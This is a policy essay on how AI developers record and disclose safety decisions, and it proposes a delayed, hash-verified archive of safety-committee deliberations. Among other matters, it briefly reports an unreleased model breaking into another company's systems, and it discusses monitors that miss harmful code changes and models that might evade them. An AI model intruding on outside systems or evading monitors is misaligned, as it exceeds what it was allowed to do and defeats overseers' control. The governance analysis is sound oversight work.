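Forwarding the feedback means that objections to the conclusion reach people with power over the company in a separate form. But Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the objections. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic now wants to restrict its most sensitive information as the company grows. The public gets a version that discloses each redaction.

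Anthropic must also hire an outside reviewer if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk. The reviewer sees an almost unredacted copy and publishes any disagreements. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also review its decisions since the previous report to start using powerful models inside the company, explaining how it made them and whether they still seem reasonable. However, the company writes this account of its safety decisions itself, and only months after making them.

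Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version of a framework first published in May 2024. When the company issued the third version in September 2025, it said it would review a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached a critical capability level. The 2026 version adds a section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

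A public explanation can leave much open, as a decision OpenAI made in August 2026 shows. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra, and announced this the next day. Under its framework, it had to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many tasks involving Astra had stopped, but some training and testing continued under stricter security. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

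The public learned of this judgment far sooner than it would have under the Fed's timetable. But the August 18 account doesn't mention the instruction to halt or explain how continuing the work was consistent with it. OpenAI may have decided that the new controls met the standard, or that the instruction didn't apply while it was still unsure about the model. Each reading would set a different precedent for the next model. If the Safety Advisory Group considered the question, its record should show which reading it chose and whether anyone objected.

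### Changing the framework

Developers explain changes to their rules more fully than they explain individual decisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists twelve changes from the previous version. For example, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because staff had not been using them, and it moved political persuasion to other policies because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. In its newer governance document, OpenAI promises to publish material changes to that document, with reasons, within 30 days.

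Anthropic's change log sometimes also explains what a rule means. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Someone asked in discussion whether a model would cross it if overall progress stayed steady but would have been much slower without AI tools. In July 2026 Anthropic answered no, because other factors might keep slowing progress by as much as AI sped it up. Anyone who applies the threshold later will know how the company understood it. The log doesn't show who asked the question or whether a particular model had made it urgent.

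On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. Eight days later, it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. The reason given in the log is that the dangers the standard was meant to address did not require protection against such insiders. That may be the whole explanation, but only a record of the discussion could show whether anyone had also worried about meeting the old wording in time.

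Such questions will soon arise again at OpenAI. The company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that models are reaching thresholds it mostly set in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version of the framework when it classified Astra in September.

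Outside reviewers may not be free to describe how a document changed. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had assessed the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI published a list of recommendations from the review process, showing which it had adopted or rejected and why. METR had wanted to compare OpenAI's final paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed up a request for clearer thresholds. Because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions did not change.

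### What the law makes developers keep

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its framework how long it will keep these papers. Three sets of rules now partly address this.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A developer may redact these publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

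The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required more. Developers would have had to keep a complete copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and keep the original for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years, according to ZwillGen. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and appears to have adopted California's shorter retention rule.

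The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the longest retention period of the three and is the only one that mentions decisions. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
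| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Complete safety protocol and test records | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Information redacted from published documents | Apparently 5 years |
| EU code | Detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release |
| EU code | Information gathered about serious incidents | At least 5 years |
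| EU code | Key decisions in assessing and reducing risk | No separate period |

California's rule only requires developers to keep what they cut from documents they published. If a member of OpenAI's advisory group argued against a release and nobody put the argument into such a document, the company could delete the notes without breaking this rule. The EU code comes closer to requiring a decision record, because signatories must be able to show officials their key decisions and justify some of their choices of method. But they don't have to keep the material in one place as long as they can assemble it on request, and a short note of each decision might be enough. The code doesn't require them to record who disagreed.

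### The gap between keeping and publishing

These laws allow a company to destroy its records when the retention period ends, whereas a government archive opens its files after a waiting period. California's retention period is five years, the same as the Fed's official lag, but the Fed's actual lag is often nearly six. A developer that followed the Fed's timetable but kept papers only as long as SB 53 requires could have destroyed some of them before they were due for release. The EU's ten-year period is longer than the lags at both the Fed and the Bank of England.

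The public can't easily get the papers from regulators either. The EU code entitles officials to review technical documentation, as CIO Dive notes, but they must protect confidential information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. California's public-records law exempts the incident reports and internal risk assessments that the state receives. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that greater transparency can advance accountability, but the act provides it mainly through what developers publish at the time.

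Records can be useful even when the public can't see them. A regulator who can ask for a justification may deter a careless one, and can act while the model is still in use. Outside experts are also gaining more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under agreed rules for talking to employees and for publication. These evaluators may discover problems years before a historian could. But they assess how well the models and safeguards work, so a reader would still need the company's internal records to learn how its leaders weighed the findings.

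### Private papers in *Musk v. OpenAI*

So far, outsiders have read an AI developer's old private deliberations mainly because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its mission. The lawsuit made public emails and diary entries from the company's first years. Like Fed officials before 1993, the writers had not expected the public to read their words.

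The papers show that some of the founders' plans differed from what they were telling the public. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing would help with recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI released this exchange in March 2024 to defend itself. People who joined or supported OpenAI in 2016 because of its openness could not have known that its leaders already expected to reduce it.

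Other papers concern control of the company. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI. In the same email they asked Sam Altman, now the chief executive, why he wanted that title so much. Two months later Brockman wrote in his diary that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because "it was a lie" if they became a for-profit company three months later. The entry became public in January 2026, just over eight years after he wrote it, which is about the lag the Bank of England chose.

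These papers are good evidence of what individuals were thinking but weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended, because a diary entry may record a worry that its writer soon dropped. The Fed's transcripts have a similar limitation, but they show how colleagues responded and what the group then decided.

Litigants also choose documents to help them win. Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging lines from Brockman's diary. OpenAI accused Musk of taking them out of context, and published longer passages and notes suggesting that Musk had supported a for-profit company. The public could compare the two partisan selections but could not read the full records. A scheduled archive includes the dull meetings too, so readers can tell whether a remark was typical. The Fed's first transcripts were uneventful and nobody would have filed them in court, but they showed how the committee normally worked.

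The legal claims also determine what the disclosed records are about. Musk's case was about money, promises and control, so it revealed much less about how OpenAI judged the safety of particular models. A mistaken safety decision that happened to do no harm might never lead to a lawsuit, and a settlement can end a lawsuit before the records are disclosed. A release schedule would cover sound decisions as well as mistaken ones that did no harm.

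Lawsuits may also discourage people from writing things down, because nobody can predict which documents a court will open, or when. In October 2025, Sutskever testified about a long memo criticizing Altman that he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors two years earlier, before they briefly removed Altman as chief executive. He had used a form of disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak, but a copy survived and Musk's lawyers questioned him about it. Sutskever took that precaution before Musk sued, so the lawsuit did not cause it, but employees who followed his testimony have learned that even a disappearing message can become an exhibit. Laws that require developers to keep more documents without saying when anyone may read them leave employees exposed to that risk and give the public no assurance of ever seeing the record.

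## A delayed-release rule for AI safety decisions

No AI developer, law or published proposal appears to provide for releasing records of safety deliberations on a fixed date years later. Developers publish some of what they know about a model's risks, show more of it to regulators or outside evaluators, and keep the rest to themselves. A delayed-release rule would set a date when the public could read these records instead of having to trust developers about what they contain.

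### The nearest existing ideas

Most rules and proposals sort information by who may read it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit. They would share more sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, applied this division to facts about a coming training run. A company might tell the public that its data center is secure enough to meet its commitments, but tell only the government which security level it has reached. The 2024 commitments set no date for releasing the rest to the public.

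A few proposals involve delay, but they concern facts about models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) suggests that developers first tell auditors and regulators how their internal models relate to their public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. The delay would keep rivals from learning of a new training run long before the product came out. Some advocates of disclosure laws would also let companies wait a few months before describing an unreleased model, or less if AI progress sped up sharply. These delays protect product launches, and the disclosures that follow would not reveal who had objected to a decision or why.

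Outside reviewers come closer. They read the confidential version of a company's risk report, publish a judgment and state whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

How much the public gets to see depends heavily on the subject. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.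 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

The confidential version of a report can also differ in substance from the public one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of the difference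 within three months because METR had read both versions and could describe it. If no evaluator had read the confidential version, the public would have learned of the difference only through a later release.

### One decision, published in stages

An invented case shows what a rule would have to settle. A company uses 100 tasks to test whether its models can do AI research unaided. Its safety framework says that a person must approve every change a model makes to the company's training code once that model solves 20 of the tasks. The company expects its next model to solve about 30. In March 2027, staff propose raising the threshold to 40 because many of the easier tasks turned out to need no research skill.

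The head of the testing team, one of the safety committee's six members, objects in writing. Below the threshold, an automatic monitor checks the model's code instead of a person. She tried the monitor on 50 deliberately harmful changes, and it missed six. Her colleagues reply that a second monitor, due in May, should catch those. The committee votes five to one to raise the threshold, and the chief executive approves.

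The company keeps the objection, the reply, a transcript of the meeting and the papers the committee read, but doesn't try to record every earlier conversation. It also asks both sides to write down what would change their minds. The objector would accept the new threshold if the two monitors together missed no more than one harmful change in 50. The majority would restore the old one if they missed more than three in 50. Later readers can then hold the members to the tests the members chose.

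| | March 2027 (same day) | September 2028 (18 months) | March 2032 (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Old and new thresholds, models affected, vote count | Results of the tests that each side set | Any later decisions that relied on this one |
| Reasons | Summary of both sides, including the six missed changes | Committee papers, with redactions | Committee papers, with fewer redactions |
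| Objection and reply | One paragraph each | Full paraphrase | Original documents |
| Discussion | Nothing | Nothing | Transcript |
| Names | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive and committee members |

The company immediately discloses that six changes were missed, because outsiders need this to judge the risk while the model is in use. It withholds the kinds of change that got through, since an attacker, or a model trying to evade the monitor, could use that information. The five-year delay applies mainly to the record of who said what.

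Leaving out names protects people less in a committee of six than in the Fed's minutes. A phrase such as "the head of testing" would identify the objector, and her writing style might identify her to anyone who knew it. The first two releases therefore paraphrase the arguments and omit job titles. Her colleagues will still know who objected. The rule could let her sign her objection from the start, but that would also reveal how the other five voted, so the committee would have to accept that possibility in advance. Junior staff who ran the tests but took no part in the decision would stay anonymous even in 2032.

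The company also needs limits on what it may withhold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for evaluators' reports. A developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

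Those grounds were designed for a report that comes out promptly, and some weaken over time more than others. A commercial secret from 2027 will rarely deserve protection in 2032, so that ground could lapse unless an outside reviewer agrees to extend it. Instructions for making a weapon may be just as dangerous after five years. Legal privilege is the easiest ground to abuse, because a company could route every awkward question through its lawyers and then withhold the whole exchange. The rule could prevent some of this by blocking any threshold change until the committee has filed reasons and objections that contain no legal advice.

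### What should open the file early

Charnock, Williams and their colleagues list events that should prompt a fresh outside assessment, including a big jump in capability, a change in monitoring, a serious incident and the failure of a safety control. An archive needs a shorter list, because speakers must be able to rely on the delay. In the invented case, two events would justify early release: a serious incident involving a model that the change covered, or the two monitors missing more than three harmful changes in 50, which is the majority's own test. The company might not report either event promptly, and outsiders may be unable to see it, but an evaluator working inside the company could report it.

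Early release after a failure discourages candor, because members lose their protection in the cases where they would look worst. The Fed ended its memoranda in 1976, which suggests that this problem should be taken seriously. An early-release event should therefore bring forward only the material due at 18 months, which does not name committee members. The transcript would stay closed until March 2032 whatever happened.

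The drawback is that investigators of a serious accident would want to know who had dismissed the objection, and the publication rule would not give them that information. They could still question people or use whatever legal powers they had.

### Proving that nobody rewrote the record

A reader in 2032 has to know that the company didn't alter its record to look better in the meantime, and a cryptographic hash makes this possible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and the same file always produces the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string.

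On the day of the decision, the company publishes a hash of the complete record somewhere it can't later edit, such as a regulator's register. When the record is released, anyone can hash it with the same function and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the record existed in March 2027 and has not been changed since.

An outsider could guess the contents of a short record, such as a vote count, by hashing "five to one", "four to two" and so on until one matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the file before hashing it and reveals the string only when it releases the record.

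A redacted record can't be checked against a hash of the full record, because removing a single word changes the hash. The company can instead divide the record into sections, add a different random string to each and hash them separately. It then hashes the list of section hashes and publishes only that final hash in 2027. In September 2028 it releases the open sections with their random strings, but only the hashes of the closed ones. A reader hashes the open sections, combines the results with the closed sections' hashes in the original order, hashes that list and compares the result with the hash published in 2027. A match confirms that the open sections are unaltered, and the list shows how many sections remain closed. An editor should write the paraphrased objection before the company hashes the record and include it in the file, so that this check covers it too.

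A hash can't show that the record was honest or complete. If somebody left the objection out in March 2027, the hash will still match the record without it. A company could also prepare several versions, publish a hash for each and release the most flattering one. Giving every decision a single numbered entry in a public list would make this much harder. Researchers sometimes find weaknesses in hash functions, so a company that wants the proof to last could publish hashes from two functions of different design.

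### Who holds the archive

A hash is useless if the file is lost, so the company should keep one copy and deposit a sealed one with an institution likely to outlast it, such as a university library or a public archive. Charnock and Williams's group mention a similar arrangement for evaluators' notes, called escrow, in which a neutral party holds the material until an agreed condition is met.

The custodian could hold the file encrypted, with the key divided among five parties so that any three can open it. No single careless or hostile key holder could then leak the file or block its release. The five might be the company, the archive, an evaluator and two trustees whom the employees choose.

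The custodian's right to publish matters more than the technology. If the custodian needs the company's consent on the release date, the company can delay publication forever by continuing to review redactions. New Zealand's ministers keep a similar power over cabinet papers. The deposit agreement should let the custodian publish on the due date unless an outside reviewer has upheld a specific redaction. The company should also pay for storage and review at the start, while it has the money.

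### How long to wait when the technology moves quickly

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models now have time horizons of about 27 hours.

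At that rate, the length of the tasks models can do would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase, going from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take about five months of full-time work. In five years it would double nearly 17 times, an increase of about 100,000 times, to tasks that take about 1,400 working years. The five-year figure is useless as a forecast, but it shows how little anyone in 2027 can know about the world in which people will read the transcript.

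Fast progress makes some secrets lose their value sooner. The research methods that Anthropic redacted in November 2026 might be worth a great deal to a rival now and much less after five doublings. That favors releasing technical material after a short delay. But some methods will stay useful for longer, so a reviewer would still have to check each one.

An 18-month lag does much less to make members feel safe. At the 5% yearly discount used earlier, it leaves them with 93% of their concern about reputation, compared with 77% for a five-year lag. Most will still be working in the same industry after 18 months, perhaps for a rival or looking for investors. The first release in the invented case therefore omits committee members' names, and the transcript comes out later.

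A safety rule can last much longer than the model that prompted it. OpenAI judged Astra in 2026 by thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. After 18 months, the model in the invented case would probably be obsolete, but the company might still be using the threshold of 40 or arguing about its replacement. Staff, directors and regulators could then use the record to check whether the second monitor worked and whether the company had kept its promise to restore the old threshold if it didn't.

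By 2032 the chief executive may have left and the committee may no longer exist, so there may be little chance to hold the decision-makers accountable in office. Members would mainly have their reputations at stake, as Ben Bernanke did when the Fed released its 2008 transcripts. The transcript would still help anyone interpreting a later rule based on this one, for example by showing what the committee had counted as a research task.

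Records of 50 decisions would be more useful than a single record because readers could count how often the overruled member's test came out in her favor. If objectors were right in 20 cases, committees should probably listen to them more, and if they were right in only two, the majority's confidence would look more justified. Lawsuits expose too few decisions for anyone to make that count. The written tests also help with the problem that people can't see a disaster that was prevented, because the second monitor passes or fails whether or not a disaster follows.

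No evidence favors 18 months over 12 or 24. The period should be long enough for most commercial secrets to lose their value and short enough that the rule is still in use when the records are released, but a company can only guess at both. The company could instead tie release to an event, such as withdrawing the model from service, but then it would control the date. Employees and outsiders can rely on a fixed date.

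Any delay in releasing evidence of present danger would be a mistake. If the relaxed threshold contributed to a catastrophe in the summer of 2027, neither later release would help the people harmed.

### Objections

Unlike the Fed, which exercises powers that Congress gave it, an AI developer is a private company, and private companies don't normally publish their arguments. That is a good reason to keep the rule narrow, so it should cover decisions under the safety framework and leave out prices, hiring and product plans. On safety decisions, developers have already accepted some duty to explain themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making". Many of the people who bear the risk of a bad decision are also neither customers nor shareholders. None of this gives the public a legal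 right to the transcript, so without a new law, developers would have to agree to the rule.

Courts are a harder problem. Charnock and Williams's group warn that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them with evaluators. An overruled objection would be strong evidence for anyone suing the company, so its lawyers will prefer that nobody record one. A deposit agreement can require the custodian to warn the company of a demand and to ask the judge for confidential treatment, but the judge can refuse.

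A statute could keep transcripts and names out of civil lawsuits until their release date while leaving test results available to injured people. Fed officials wanted similar protection for their memoranda in the 1970s. Legislators might reasonably refuse to give AI companies this protection. A company without it should tell its employees that a court could open the record early, because promising more secrecy than it can deliver would do more damage than promising less.

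Rivals and attackers might also benefit from the records. Redaction and delay reduce much of this risk, but rivals learning from one another is not always harmful. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out that companies find it legally and socially hard to share details privately, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that existing publications are usually too vague for a competitor to copy a safety method and test it. A record of why one monitor failed could keep another company from relying on the same design. The hard cases are those where the same details would also help that company build more powerful models, as Anthropic feared in November.

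A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and some earlier promises have been poorly kept. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI published no system card, the usual safety document, for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Both companies had promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models. If an outside custodian holds the records, a company can stop depositing new ones but can't recover those already deposited, and outsiders will notice when the numbered hashes stop appearing.

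The custodian's copy and prepaid storage would also protect the older records if the company failed. A buyer or liquidator would have little reason to keep paying for an archive that might embarrass somebody, and might regard the papers as property to sell. The agreement would have to state clearly that the right to publish survives a sale or bankruptcy, and even then a bankruptcy court might have to decide whether it does.

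The best-supported objection is that people will hold their discussions off the record. Officials in several governments have avoided making records that others might read, and Charnock and Williams's group expect that some employees may censor themselves or switch channels when evaluators are present. Pressure to publish could also discourage developers from examining their own practices, since they might have to disclose what they find, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on internal deployments.

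The rule can make the recorded meeting worth using, whereas forbidding private conversation would be futile and probably harmful. If a threshold change takes effect only after the committee files its reasons and any objections, the majority needs the record as much as the dissenter does. The record also protects a dissenter by proving that she gave a warning. Evaluators with employee-like access are well placed to attend the meetings and check that the file resembles what happened. Charnock and Williams's group already suggests that they sit in on relevant meetings to see whether decisions follow the written process. These measures would more easily reveal an objection left out of the file than one that an employee never dared to raise.

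### Three alternatives

The simplest alternative is to release nothing. This costs no money, reveals nothing to rivals, and might preserve the most candor. But a company can't guarantee that its records will stay private, as OpenAI's founders found when a lawsuit exposed their emails and diaries. The company's later staff would also have to rely on memory to explain why a threshold was set at 40.

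A company could also publish its reasons promptly, without names, and release nothing later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposes something similar. Developers would have to publish redacted safety cases for scientists and the public to evaluate, but would not need a regulator's approval. Cotra goes further and wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She argues that this lets outside scientists form their own views and makes it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

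Reasons published promptly are better for controlling present risk than any delayed transcript, because people can still act on them. They show less about disagreement, because the company writes them after it has decided and has an interest in sounding sure. The gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and the private estimate shows how much doubt a company can leave out of what it publishes. A company that knows its working papers will be released in 18 months has a reason to write a more accurate summary today, so a developer has good reason to adopt both prompt reasons and delayed release.

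Confidential access lets reviewers see the full evidence and ask questions. METR now has employee-like access at Anthropic, and a regulator with similar access could intervene before a model did harm. Employees might also speak more freely to a few professionals than to the public. But confidentiality slows the work. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* recounts that for months only a small group within METR could discuss the material for its Frontier Risk Report, while company lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers. When the evaluators could talk to a wider range of experts, many new considerations came up.

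The essay's ideal is that anyone could see almost all AI research as it happens, except model weights and some private data. The essay acknowledges that this would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead over China. Because there would be no delay, it also wouldn't help people who need privacy to think aloud.

A current dispute in Britain concerns whether confidential access should extend to a parliamentary committee. The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company's research. On December 4, 2026, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material could help other developers go faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) acknowledged the case for not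 publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Neither letter mentions publishing the material later. If the committee gets its copy, its members can question Anthropic about evidence that their constituents can't see. If it doesn't, the public will have to rely on what METR and Anthropic say. Either way, Anthropic could still deposit the redacted passages now, publish their hash and name a date for their release. That would not help the committee this month, but it would let someone eventually check whether the redactions had hidden only what Anthropic described.
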